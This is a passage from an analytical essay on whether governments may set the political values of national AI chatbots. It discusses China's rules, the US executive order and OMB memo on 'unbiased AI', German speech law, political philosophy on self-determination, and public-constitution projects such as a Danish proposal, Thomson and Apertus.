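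Lin also reported that providers had to cut off any user who asked improper questions three times in a row or five times in a day. The standard contains a similar rule, but providers set the limit themselves and must announce it. Such a rule affects questions as well as answers, since a user close to the limit may stop asking.

The state has also supplied training material. People's Daily, the Communist Party's official newspaper, developed a "mainstream values corpus" of text that reflects what party leaders consider safe for a model to learn from. Ball and Hackemann take this from Lin's article too. They also report that in 2023 Chinese authorities blocked Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing models and datasets. The block makes foreign material harder to get, and so the official corpus more useful. Developers do not appear to be required to use the corpus. The standard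 allows foreign data, which it defines to include text from Hong Kong and Taiwan, as long as the developer combines it "reasonably" with domestic data.

In May 2024 the CAC also revealed plans for its own chatbot, based partly on Xi's political philosophy. A state that builds its own chatbot pays for it directly, whereas under the Measures private companies bear the cost.

### The American condition on federal purchases

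President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. "Woke" is a mostly hostile term for progressive views on race and gender. The order directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids a model from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

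The order gives the example of an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when users requested pictures. The complaint is reasonable because the users had not asked for the change and it made the pictures historically wrong. A rule against hidden slants of this kind would also cover the monarchy's undisclosed recasting of its insult law.

But the order's idea of neutrality is itself partisan in places. DEI is the only dogma it names, and its description of DEI includes the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model that presented a contested theory of racism as settled fact would plainly be at fault, but it is less clear whether a vendor could safely let its model explain the theory and the evidence for it. A cautious vendor might train its model to say as little as possible about it, just as a cautious Chinese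 developer trains its model to refuse too much.

The order does let vendors satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing ideological judgements through the system prompt, specifications or test results. A vendor could therefore sell a model with an openly disclosed political slant, as long as the slant did not make its factual answers untrue. China's Measures contain no such exception.

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which also sets rules for federal purchasing, turned the order into instructions for agencies in December 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) restates the two principles but drops the words "such as DEI", which makes it more even-handed than the order. The memorandum covers every language model an agency buys, whatever the intended use, except national security systems and models obtained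 under free open-source licences. It still encourages agencies to comply when buying national security systems.

At a minimum, an agency must request the vendor's acceptable-use policy, a summary of how the model was built and tested, guidance for users, and a channel for reporting biased answers. It may also request system prompts, descriptions of content filters, and the results of bias tests. If a vendor breaches the principles and refuses to correct the problem, the agency can end the contract, and under the order the vendor then pays to remove the system.

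An agency may also ask a vendor what it changed to comply with any other government's regulations. That could reveal some foreign adaptations, but the wording covers only a change that OpenAI made because Emirati law required it, and perhaps not one that it made because an Emirati customer wanted it. The American agency receiving the information would have no duty to publish it for Emirati residents.

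From 11 December 2025, new contracts had to include the principles, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*, an entry in a database of technology rules, lists the memorandum as in force from 11 March. The memorandum will lapse on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it. The executive order has no expiry date, but a later president could revoke it.

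Enforcement looks weak. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) mainly objects that agencies need to revise existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", even though most of the large developers already had contracts. xAI had signed an 18-month deal in September 2025 to supply its chatbot Grok for 42 cents per agency, and OpenAI's one-dollar contract was due to run until August 2026. Under the memorandum, agencies should revise a contract, where practicable, before they use an option to extend it. The gap may therefore narrow as the old deals end, but this is not guaranteed. Hickok also objects that vendors evaluate their own models and that complaints go to the vendor. The memorandum handles complaints somewhat better than she suggests, because agencies must also give their own staff a way to report violations, although members of the public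 get no such right.

Her group was part of a coalition that warned OMB about Grok, so she is not a neutral observer, but her example is serious. Grok had repeated talking points from Holocaust denial and claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, which are hard to reconcile with historical accuracy. As of March 2026, the administration had continued to expand its use of Grok, including on a military platform open to more than 3 million people. If officials overlook such answers while they act against DEI, vendors will learn that the rule applies in practice to only one side's politics.

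### Whether the American order affects the public

The order does not apply to the chatbots that Americans use at home. It states that the federal government "should be hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private marketplace. Its scope is almost the reverse of that of China's Measures, which cover services for the public and exempt internal use.

The rules affect people who deal with the government. If an agency puts a chatbot on its website to explain benefits, the rules cover it, and the memorandum allows the agency to demand extra documents for such public-facing models. The rules also affect people indirectly, through the reports and letters that officials draft with a model's help.

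The government's terms could also indirectly affect ordinary products. A vendor can meet them cheaply with a separate system prompt, which leaves its public chatbot unchanged. But if it changes the post-training of a model that serves all its customers, everyone gets the result. Hickok points out that the public cannot see what "government versions" companies may have supplied, so outsiders cannot easily tell which approach a vendor has taken. Judging by the prices, vendors probably do not seek these contracts mainly for immediate revenue. A company might adjust its public model to stay on good terms with an administration that also controls export licences and regulation, but neither the order nor the memorandum requires it to.

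### Other governments, and bans on Holocaust denial

China is unlikely to be the only state that presses developers to follow its politics. Ball and Hackemann mention reports of state intervention, or of attempts to build politically aligned models, in Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran. They cite no statute for any of the five, and a government that funds a politically aligned model does not necessarily require other developers to do the same.

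Democracies also pass laws that restrict what a chatbot may say. Germany punishes people who publicly deny the Holocaust in a way that could disturb the peace, and France has a comparable law. Legislators wrote these laws for human speakers, so courts may have to decide how they apply to a chatbot answering one person in private. But a company that offers a chatbot in Germany still has good reason to train it not to deny the Holocaust. This approach has the same form as China's, since the law applies to everyone and the company pays for compliance.

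One could object that Germany also requires a viewpoint, because German law allows only one answer to whether the Holocaust happened. This is partly true. The German state has decided a question of history and enforces its decision with criminal penalties, which people who believe in very broad freedom of speech reject even for obvious lies.

The ban still leaves a chatbot far more room than the Chinese rules do. It covers a narrow falsehood that overwhelming evidence refutes, and it does not protect the current government from criticism. A chatbot can comply by declining to answer, since Germany has no test that penalises refusals. It can also explain what deniers claim and why they are wrong, describe the law, and give the arguments for repealing it. In the monarchy, by contrast, a resident who asks about the insult law gets an answer that leaves out the critics' arguments against it.

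China's Measures also prohibit false information but, unlike a ban on denying a particular historical fact, they do not specify which claims are false. The authorities can decide that later, including when the claim concerns their own conduct, so a developer has to guess what they will decide.

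## The view that a government may speak for its people

German courts hand down their judgments "in the name of the people", and Chinese regulators claim to act for theirs. A government that wants a say over a chatbot's answers can make the same claim. A defender could set out the argument in five steps:

1. No model is neutral, because every model favours some values over others.
2. Someone therefore has to choose the values.
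3. A foreign company has no mandate from the population that will use the model.
4. The state is the recognised body through which a people acts.
5. The state may therefore choose the values of a national model.

The conclusion is only that the state has the right to choose, even if it chooses badly, just as a parliament that passes a bad tax law keeps its right to tax. In the hypothetical monarchy, the ministry would point out that an American company already decides how its chatbot describes the law on insulting the ruler, and that no resident gave the company that job.

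### Who makes the argument

Governments rarely go through all five steps of the argument, and they usually start with the complaint about the foreign company. Yew and colleagues connect this complaint with "Westphalian" sovereignty, a political scientist's term for keeping outside powers from exercising authority on a state's territory. Taiwan and South Korea pushed for national models partly because of how the leading companies' chatbots had answered politically charged questions. At the Paris AI summit in 2025, President Macron called "technological sovereignty" a strategic imperative for France. The Chinese government had gone further in a 2010 white paper, which introduced the idea that a country should be sovereign over the internet within its borders. But the argument also requires a state to speak for its people, and a state can keep outside powers out without doing that.

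OpenAI reports that governments consistently ask for "sovereign AI they can build with us", not just translated systems. It says AI must be locally relevant, which includes "reflecting cultural norms and values". OpenAI is a seller describing its customers' wishes, so its report is decent evidence of what governments want but poor evidence of what their citizens want. The company does not explain why a government would be the right source for its population's norms.

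*Why Abu Dhabi's AI deals have global implications* (2026), an editorial in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National about the November agreements, presents the emirate as showing that technology and "reliable government can reinforce one another". It also calls for oversight and ways to challenge decisions. The editorial praises the government's competence but doesn't go as far as defending its right to set a model's values. Competence in services such as issuing food permits does not ensure that a government will describe its critics accurately.

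### Evidence that no model is neutral

The best evidence for the first step comes from Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*. They tested 19 models from eight countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the UAE. Earlier researchers had mostly used political questionnaires, but a model's answers to those can change with the wording, and few people use a chatbot that way. Instead, they asked each model to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, without mentioning opinions, in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what its writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". In their example, the model rated a description of Edward Snowden, who leaked secret American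 surveillance documents, as "neutral".

The researchers also labelled each person with political positions, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, and averaged the scores for each of 61 labels. The results differed mainly along a scale from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which accounted for 54.7% of the variation. Google's Gemini and Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values, were near the progressive end. Two Arabic-oriented models, Silma and G42's Jais, were at the conservative end.

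The gap was especially clear when Buyl and colleagues compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models mostly favoured Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. But models from the same country also differed. Gemini was more favourable to people associated with progressive causes, and Grok to those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. So a government that objects to "American values" in a chatbot is partly objecting to one company's choices.

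The study has weaknesses. Each model graded its own descriptions, so the grading may account for some of the differences. Western figures were overrepresented, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Buyl and colleagues did not try to establish what caused the differences, and part of the cause may lie outside the companies. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies indicating that government control of the media already affects models' output through their training data. If so, a government that controls its newspapers may have some influence over the global version before it buys anything.

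The results support the claim that models differ in their values, but not that all their answers are equally slanted. A model that describes a peaceful activist more warmly than a dictator may just be giving the relevant facts about both. Tijl De Bie, a co-author of the study, goes further and argues that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved", according to Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*. But he also accepts that a model can be more balanced by describing different viewpoints. In the monarchy, both the full answer and the silent recasting involve choices about emphasis. The resident learns only from the full answer that courts have jailed people and that jurists object, so the impossibility of perfect neutrality is a poor reason to leave those facts out.

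### Whether one body has to choose

The second step, from "every model has values" to "someone has to choose them", is too quick, because several bodies could each choose the values of their own model. De Bie compares AI with journalism, which cannot be free of values either. Liberal democracies responded by protecting press freedom, and he suggests that governments should likewise prevent AI monopolies instead of imposing ideological limits. Buyl and colleagues warn that rules enforcing "neutrality" are open to political abuse because nobody can define the term well.

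They also expect their findings to encourage governments to support home-grown models, particularly for languages with little digital text. The two recommendations are compatible if the state adds a model to those already available, but they conflict if it makes its own model the only lawful one. The defender's best reply is that a small country may not have a variety of models to choose from. Only about a million people speak Estonian, and if the market supports just one good Estonian chatbot, either the company or the state will choose for nearly everyone.

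The claim that the company has no mandate is hard to dispute. People who sign up for ChatGPT agree to use a product, but they do not elect OpenAI to decide what their country's pupils learn about its history. However, the company's lack of a mandate does not give the state one. It is possible that neither has one, and a resident can stop using a chatbot far more easily than she can leave a state. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that the state is the body through which a people acts.

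### Self-determination

*Herder on the Self-Determination of Peoples* reports the philosopher Alan Patten's distinction between three conceptions of self-determination. On a statist conception, it is the autonomy of a state. On a democratic conception, it is a people's ability to shape its own affairs. On a nationalist conception, it belongs to a cultural group, whose members may be only part of a state's population or may live in several states. The fourth step is easiest to accept in the statist sense, because other states recognise the government of the UAE. But the conclusion requires the people to have made the choice in some way.

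Margalit and Raz (1990), in *National Self-Determination*, argue that nations are plausible candidates for self-government, while the supporters of Tottenham Football Club are not, because nations are usually "encompassing groups". Such a group has a culture that covers many important parts of life and that people absorb by growing up in it. Members recognise one another as members, and their membership matters to how they see themselves. They belong without having to achieve anything, and the group is too large for everyone to know everyone else.

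These groups matter because people's goals depend on their culture. People can pursue a career, a form of family life or an art only where others share the expectations that make it possible. If the culture decays, or if outsiders despise it, its members have fewer worthwhile options and may lose self-respect. Margalit and Raz conclude that self-government is often a good way to protect such a group, but they value it only as a means to the members' well-being.

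This gives a government a good reason to want a model that handles the local dialect and literature well. If young people in the monarchy ask a model about everything, and its answers present their customs as oddities, the culture could suffer much as Margalit and Raz describe.

Margalit and Raz's account also explains why a people might be entitled to make a bad choice. The right to self-determination, they write, answers the question "who is to decide?" and not "what is the best decision?". A group's decision to form a state can bind others even when it is mistaken. Margalit and Raz would prefer an impartial tribunal, but they see no international body that could reliably enforce its decisions. A defender of national models can similarly argue that no impartial body exists to settle how a chatbot should describe a country's history, and that an American company with shareholders does not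 qualify as one.

But Margalit and Raz attach conditions to the right that make it much harder for the monarchy to use. The right belongs to the group, and Margalit and Raz rely on its members to judge what the group needs. A decision to become independent should reflect the lasting wish of an overwhelming majority. The group must also be likely to respect the basic rights of everyone in the territory, and it must act for the sake of its prosperity and self-respect. Katanga, a mineral-rich province that tried to leave Congo in 1960, could not claim the right just because it wanted to keep control of its uranium. Similarly, a ruler who wants a chatbot to hide criticism of him is using the nation's claim to protect his own interest.

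The essay is mainly about whether a territory should become a state, so applying it to chatbots is a stretch. Margalit and Raz connect the right to a broader ideal of self-government, but they limit that ideal to matters that properly belong to politics. According to the view based on individual rights, what an adult may learn about the insult law is not one of those matters.

### Shared meanings and "decent" peoples

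A defender of this view can also draw on Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983), which argues that justice depends on what goods mean to the members of a particular society. A foreign company that applies one conception of respect or privacy everywhere may therefore misunderstand a society. But Walzer adds that when members disagree about what a good means, their society must be faithful to the disagreement and provide channels for expressing it. By that standard, a national model in the monarchy should explain why many residents value respect for the ruler and why others want to repeal the law.

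Walzer also claims, in a passage that Sachs (2003) quotes, that a people can guarantee its survival only "through the medium of sovereign power". Sachs replies that a lasting international settlement depends on protecting rights, not on creating more states. Even if Walzer is right, a state can protect its people from invasion without reliably reporting their opinions.

John Rawls's theory is more helpful to governments that do not hold elections. In *The Law of Peoples*, a 1993 essay that he expanded into a book in 1999, liberal democratic peoples first agree on principles of international justice, and "decent hierarchical peoples" then accept the same principles. The hierarchical peoples are not democracies, but they honour a limited set of human rights, and Rawls argues that other peoples should respect their sovereignty.

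In the book, Rawls requires a decent people to have a "consultation hierarchy". Members of the society take part in politics through groups, and the government must consult each group's representatives. At some stage, people must be able to express dissent. Officials must take the dissent seriously and conscientiously explain how their decision serves a common idea of justice. They may not dismiss the dissenters as too ignorant to understand. Rawls's main example is an imaginary country, Kazanistan.

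A ministry could apply this to a national model without the public drafting that the second view requires. It could ask teachers, lawyers, religious bodies and minority groups how the model should treat contested subjects, publish their objections and answer them. The monarchy's silent recasting could not pass this test, because people cannot object to a change that nobody has told them about. The recasting would also damage later consultations, since a group that never hears the jurists' criticism has less reason to raise it. Rawls was mainly asking how liberal peoples should treat their neighbours, and a liberal people may have good reason to tolerate a foreign government's decision without thinking it fair to that government's own citizens.

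### Schoolbooks and public broadcasters

Defenders can also point out that nearly every state decides what children learn about its history, and many pay for broadcasters. Few people think a ministry oversteps its authority when it requires schools to teach a national poet. If a state may choose pupils' history books, it is fair to ask why it may not adapt a chatbot they use for history homework.

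The comparison with schoolbooks works well for a school chatbot that follows a published curriculum, but less well for a general assistant. A schoolbook has the same text for every pupil, so parents, journalists and opposition politicians can read it and complain. Teachers can contradict it, and pupils leave school. A general assistant answers adults in private, on any subject, and may word its answer differently each time. A government could provide some of the same openness by publishing the model's instructions, along with answers from the national and global versions to the same questions. If it keeps these secret, it cannot claim the legitimacy that a published book has.

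Broadcasting is a weaker precedent for political control than defenders might hope, because public broadcasters in many democracies are legally protected from the governments that fund or regulate them. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2014 that politicians and others close to the state could hold no more than a third of the seats on the supervisory bodies of ZDF, a national broadcaster. On that model, the state could pay for a chatbot, but an independent body would have to control its political answers. A state broadcaster that follows the government's line is a precedent for a chatbot that does the same, but people who object to the chatbot will usually object to the broadcaster too.

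### Control of a territory and representation

The main objection is that a government can control a territory without representing the people who live there. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made this point against the "Asian values" argument of the 1990s. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's former prime minister, and other leaders had argued that Asian societies put order and discipline ahead of Western political liberties.

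Sen replied in *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997) that no single set of values covers Asia, which has more than half of the world's population. He also found support for tolerance and dissent in Asian traditions, including the policies of the Indian emperors Ashoka and Akbar. Even Confucius, whom defenders of obedience liked to cite, told a man who asked how to serve a prince that he should tell the prince the truth even if it offended him. Following that advice could be illegal in a country with an insult law. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Sen added that ministers and officials have no monopoly on interpreting their culture, and that outsiders should also listen to its dissenters.

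Sen's argument requires only that people in these countries disagree about values and that the officials describing those values have a stake in how they describe them. It holds even if most people there are not liberals. The same problem can arise inside a democracy. Indigenous nations in Canada have claimed authority over their own data since 1998, and Yew and colleagues note that they made the claim against the federal government. These nations look more like encompassing groups in Margalit and Raz's sense than Canada as a whole does. If self-determination lets a people choose a model's values, the federal government may not be the right body to choose them for these nations.

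The defender has two serious answers. One is that a foreign company has to deal with somebody. OpenAI cannot hold a referendum in Abu Dhabi, and people who dislike corporate power should be wary of a company that decides which governments represent their populations. Walzer's *The Moral Standing of States* (1980) makes a related argument about foreign intervention, that outsiders should generally presume a government fits its people because they know too little to judge. But Walzer also said that a state can be presumptively legitimate abroad and illegitimate at home. His presumption gives OpenAI a reason to negotiate with a government, but it does not oblige residents to accept the result. OpenAI can also decline part of a request without trying to overthrow the government.

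The other answer is that people can affirm institutions they never voted for. In *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, Stilz compares three explanations of why colonial rule had to end: colonial powers governed unjustly, subject peoples had no democratic representation, or subject peoples could not affirm the institutions imposed on them, which she calls the associative view. The first two give little support to an unelected government that took over from a colonial power. The associative view could support it, because a people might sincerely affirm its monarchy, as many Emiratis may well do.

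Outsiders would struggle to confirm that a government speaks for its people if it punishes criticism, because frightened citizens may say the same things as contented ones. The government could provide better evidence by letting people hear its critics and answer freely, but a chatbot tuned to the official line would make that evidence harder to get. This seems to me the decisive problem for the view.

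### Estonia and the UAE

Estonia meets most of the conditions. Voters elect its parliament, the government adopts the national curriculum under a law that parliament passed, and newspapers and opposition parties can criticize the curriculum. When the state asks OpenAI to fit a school chatbot to that curriculum, it extends a decision that Estonians already know how to challenge. Still, a general election gives voters little control over the chatbot's wording, since hardly anyone votes on that issue. Estonia also has a large Russian-speaking minority, some of whom cannot vote in national elections because they lack citizenship. The state's mandate lets it teach pupils that the Soviet Union occupied the country, but it is not a good reason to hide from them that Russia disputes this.

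The UAE's claim is much weaker. Computer Weekly's *Autocratic UAE gets democratic artificial intelligence*, drawing on the American advocacy group Freedom House, describes a state that punishes dissent, has no independent media and holds no elections. The last point is slightly too strong, because Emiratis whom the rulers have placed on an electoral roll choose half of the Federal National Council, though the council is only advisory. A defender could compare the council, and the traditional gatherings where rulers hear petitions, to Rawls's consultation hierarchy. But Rawls requires officials to hear dissent and answer it, which a state that punishes dissenters does not do.

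Roughly nine in ten UAE residents are foreign nationals. Emirati citizens may well form an encompassing group, but Margalit and Raz give the right to decide on statehood only to a group that forms a substantial majority in the territory, and Emiratis are a small minority. The UAE is already a state, so this condition does not apply directly, but the reason for it still does, because Margalit and Raz wanted to protect people who live in a territory without belonging to the group. An Indian engineer who moves to Dubai agrees to obey Emirati law, but it would be odd to infer that the government also speaks for her when a chatbot describes that law.

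The argument still supports some of what the UAE might want. A model fluent in Emirati Arabic and familiar with local customs would serve the culture without concealing anything. A chatbot could also state the government's position and attribute it to the government. If only officials use the reported version of ChatGPT, as OpenAI described it, the government needs only the authority an employer has over its staff. But it would need a mandate from the population to present the same political line to residents as plain information, and its institutions don't clearly provide one.

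## The view that citizens must first authorise the values

The second view is that a government's entitlement to speak for a population must come from the people who will live with the model, not from holding power over them. On this view, a government's choice of values counts as its citizens' voice only if they authorised it and can see, contest and reverse it.

Authorisation is a procedure by which the people subject to a decision empower someone to make it for them. They could do this through a referendum, or their parliament could pass a law that lets a ministry adapt a school chatbot, much as Estonia's parliament lets the government adopt the curriculum. But a general election alone is too vague a mandate.

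### Why each condition matters

Even if the ministry in the hypothetical monarchy guesses correctly that most residents want a chatbot to speak respectfully of the ruler, it has no authority to act for them. In the same way, a neighbour has no right to sell your car without asking, even for the price you wanted. Officials also guess badly about people whose lives differ from their own. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* experiment, groups of non-experts wrote guidelines for AI and raised needs that the organisers thought expert panels were unlikely to find, such as giving legal counsel priority over parole officers.

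People also need to see what they have authorised. Residents who voted for "respect for national traditions" might not realise that they had voted for a chatbot that leaves out the court cases. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a model's values more easily when they are written in a constitution than when they come from the opaque choices of paid annotators. But publishing a constitution achieves little if nobody can follow it. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany argues that if Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, thought its constitution was inaccessible to the public, it should have written a version that suited them better.

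To contest a choice, people need somewhere to take their objections. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, notes that a handful of employees currently shape the leading models through opaque internal processes, and suggests that AI constitutions could give outsiders something to contest. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* warns, however, that the more thorough a company's document is, the more it appears to resolve questions that the public should still be debating. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether anyone has to answer the objections. In the monarchy, complaining about the chatbot's account of the insult law might itself break that law, so a complaints form would be worthless without legal protection for the people who use it.

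The last condition, reversal, protects people who change their minds and people who were too young to vote the first time. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) makes the related argument that individuals should be able to switch providers and take their accumulated data with them. It describes people who can leave as citizens and those who cannot as subjects. But leaving helps only the person who leaves, so a population that regrets its choice also needs a way to repeal it for everyone. A change to a system prompt is easy to reverse, while filtering of the training data is very expensive to undo, so a government that takes this condition seriously has a reason to prefer the shallower techniques.

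### A living constitution for Denmark

In *Living constitutions* (2026), Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues at the University of Southern Denmark make the fullest proposal for meeting these conditions, using a Danish national model as their example. They argue that if a country builds such a model without writing a constitution for it, the model will at best inherit the values of the large foreign developers.

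They want the document to have five properties:

- Iterative: people can revise it through a defined procedure, and nobody changes it silently.
- Modular: it has separate sections, so that people can amend one without reopening the rest.
- Justifiable: readers can trace each statement to a source that explains why it is there.
- Positional: it identifies who wrote it and for whom.
- Legitimate: representatives of everyone affected take part in writing it, and the drafters genuinely take their opinions into account.

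The last property draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a norm is legitimate only if everyone affected could agree to it in free and reasoned discussion. Danes will not agree about everything, so Beltoft and colleagues propose marking every provision as settled, contested or underdetermined.

A provision is settled if deliberation produces a text to which nobody has a material objection. Most provisions should end up this way, and commitments based on human rights start this way. A provision is contested if people still disagree in good faith after deliberating and their disagreement follows social position. The constitution then contains a primary wording and at least one minority wording, all with equal standing and each with a record of who proposed it and why. A provision is underdetermined if the drafters deliberately leave it open, for instance because the model will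 operate in countries whose laws conflict.

If a pupil asked a Danish school chatbot to show the cartoons of Muhammad that the newspaper Jyllands-Posten published in 2005, some Danes would want it to show them as part of the country's recent history, while many Danish Muslims might prefer that it only describe them. That disagreement could qualify as contested, but whoever asked for the marking would have to show that it survives informed discussion, belongs to a recognisable group and concerns values. Whether the newspaper published the cartoons could not qualify, because evidence settles it. Under the same rule, the monarchy's ministry could ask for a contested marking on whether the insult law is fair, but not on whether courts have jailed people under it.

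Beltoft and colleagues add that the same people should draft the primary and minority wordings. Otherwise the minority could lose the argument because its text was poorly drafted. They leave it to the people who train and deploy the model to decide how it should handle a contested provision. It could present the range of positions, follow the primary wording unless someone selects another, or pass the matter to a human.

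Any citizen could propose or challenge a provision, but a committee of citizens and developers would make the decisions. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that only the committee has delegated power. They class the open input from citizens as largely "tokenism", a term from Sherry Arnstein's 1969 scale of public participation, because nobody has to act on it.

The committee could start from a 2016 survey of 300,000 Danes, which ranked the welfare society, freedom, trust, equality in law and gender equality as their top values. The drafters could also borrow from the professional ethics of doctors, journalists and social workers, who have spent decades on problems that will also arise when a model is used in public services. The constitution would have to meet at least the standards set by Danish and European law.

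### The simulation of bad actors

One worry is that people will abuse open participation. Beltoft and colleagues tested this with an agent-based model, a simulation in which many simple actors follow fixed rules.

Beltoft and colleagues simulate a society with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. Developers, whom they assume to be honest, hold half the committee's seats, and a lottery among the citizens fills the rest. In each of 100 rounds, citizens propose 20 provisions, and some citizens review existing provisions and may claim that one deserves contested status. Every provision is either harmful or harmless, but the actors can't see which. Honest committee members judge this correctly 85% of the time. Bad members vote for a harmful provision 95% of the time. A provision passes if at least half the committee votes for it.

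Bad citizens can try to capture the constitution by proposing harmful provisions, or dilute it by swamping the committee with false claims of disagreement. A run succeeds if at least 90% of the provisions in the final document are harmless. At least 95% of runs succeeded with up to 55% bad citizens when all of them tried capture, up to 80% when all tried dilution, and up to 65% when they were split between the two.

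Beltoft and colleagues summarise this as robustness to 50% bad actors among citizens, provided that 75% of the committee means well. Citizens hold half the seats, so if half of all citizens are bad actors, about a quarter of the committee will be too. A harmful proposal then gets about 12 votes from bad members and 6 from honest members who misjudge it, well short of the 25 it needs.

The honest developers are doing most of the work here. By the same arithmetic, a committee drawn entirely from those citizens would give the proposal 27 or 28 votes, and it would usually pass. The researchers' own results for populations with at least 75% bad citizens follow the same pattern:

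| Committee seats held by developers | Median share of provisions that are harmless |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 25% | 0% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 75% or more | 100% |

So the simulation mainly shows that a committee is safe when trustworthy people control it. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that reserving so many seats for developers would reduce the citizens' power. The assumption that the people in control are trustworthy is weakest in the cases that worry people most, where the suspected bad actor is the government or its supplier. In Saudi Arabia, the developers' seats would go to employees of a company that the crown prince chairs.

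A more useful finding is that the committee fell behind even with no bad citizens. An average of 465 items were still waiting at the end of a run, and only 77% of the harmless proposals had made it into the document. The committee can handle 20 items per round, and new proposals alone use up that capacity. A real assembly would need enough staff and time to keep up, or a determined group could overwhelm it with submissions.

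The simulation can't show how Danes would behave, because its results follow from probabilities that the researchers chose. It also relies on hidden labels for which provisions are harmful, while in real politics people disagree about that. The simulated bad actors work alone, whereas parties, ministries and lobby groups coordinate. The simulated population has no separate social groups, although contested status is meant to depend on them. Beltoft and colleagues left training an actual model to future work.

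### Thomson, Apertus and an earlier American experiment

Other developers have trained models on written principles and claimed some public basis for them. The information company Thomson Reuters built a model called Thomson, mainly for legal, tax and journalistic work. Although a company owns the model, *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a recipe that a wide range of institutions could follow to get a sovereign model. The developers retrained Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, to follow the Public AI Constitution, which anyone may use and modify. They rejected commercial developers' constitutions because they believed a model's principles should be open to public scrutiny.

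The researchers first compared Qwen's internal activity on politically sensitive and neutral questions, and edited its parameters to weaken the pattern that distinguished the two. Then they trained it on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer followed the constitution. The retrained models gained roughly 75 points on a test of contested geopolitical topics, which a panel of five language models graded from 0 to 100, and lost almost no general ability. Computing for the final training run of the larger Thomson model cost less than $450,000. The whole project cost about $40 million, which a small, rich country could afford.

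But "public" here describes access to the document more than its origin. Chen and colleagues describe an open project that emphasises public contribution and debate, but mention no vote. Silverman reports in *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach that could broaden access* that experts from several countries devised the constitution. Of its 14 named authors, 13 either worked on Thomson or are among the experts thanked in the Thomson report. The public can read the constitution, and users who dislike it can write their own version. However, no population authorised it, and the method would presumably work just as well whoever wrote the constitution.

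Switzerland's Apertus is closer to a national case. Its developers, who include researchers at the country's two federal institutes of technology, wrote a Swiss AI Charter of 11 articles for subjects involving moral, political, social or cultural values. They drew on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, federalism and consensus-building. They then surveyed 163 Swiss residents, about 88% of whom passed an attention check, and asked how far chatbots should follow each article.

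*Apertus* (2025) gives the average agreement as 97.3%, though the figures for the 11 articles average 96.4%. Both numbers exclude neutral and unsure answers. With those included, about 91% of answers were favourable. The developers conclude that the charter captures shared Swiss values, which is more than the survey can support. They recruited a small sample through an online survey platform and a university laboratory. Few people would reject clear answers, courtesy or the prevention of harm, and most of the articles would also suit Norway. When the developers asked people to rank the articles by importance, verified facts and sound reasoning came first. Collective decision-making, perhaps the most recognisably Swiss article, ranked among the lowest.

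The survey shows that a small group of residents liked a text that somebody else had already written. They could not choose another draft or reject the one they saw. The developers planned to open the charter to wider participation later. They did publish it in full, along with the method they used to apply it, so outsiders can check that a version of Qwen scored answers against the Swiss charter. Even a fully authorised charter has to be interpreted, and the Swiss respondents did not choose the model that interpreted theirs.

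Two years earlier, Anthropic asked a roughly representative sample of 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot through an online platform, then trained a model on the result (Anthropic, 2023). *Alignment as Jurisprudence* says this model performed as well as, or even better than, one trained on the company's own principles. However, participants could not deliberate with one another, and *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), the research paper on the experiment, acknowledges that the tests did not directly check whether the models followed their principles. Participants were consulted but did not authorise the model's values, because Anthropic designed the process and decided what to do with the result.

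### What an authorised purchase would contain

These projects all involve developers who train their own models. A government that buys a national version from a foreign company would have to put the four conditions into a contract. Suppose Denmark wanted such a version for its residents. The agreement could have five main terms:

1. Published specification. The government and the company publish every instruction and training guideline that makes the national version differ from the global version. They add a plain summary and both versions' answers to the same test questions.
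2. Vote. The specification takes effect only after the people who will use the model, or representatives they have elected, approve it.
3. Minority positions. The specification includes the positions that lost and identifies the groups that held them. The chatbot mentions the disagreement when a user asks about the subject.
4. Outside audit. An organisation independent of both parties tests the chatbot against the specification before launch and after every major update, and publishes the results.
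5. Expiry date. The agreement lapses after two years unless voters or their representatives renew it. Users then get the global version.

The company would probably resist the first term. It has some reason to keep its lists of blocked words private, since publishing them makes them easier to evade, but it could show them to the auditor. The rest of the specification only describes what the customer ordered.

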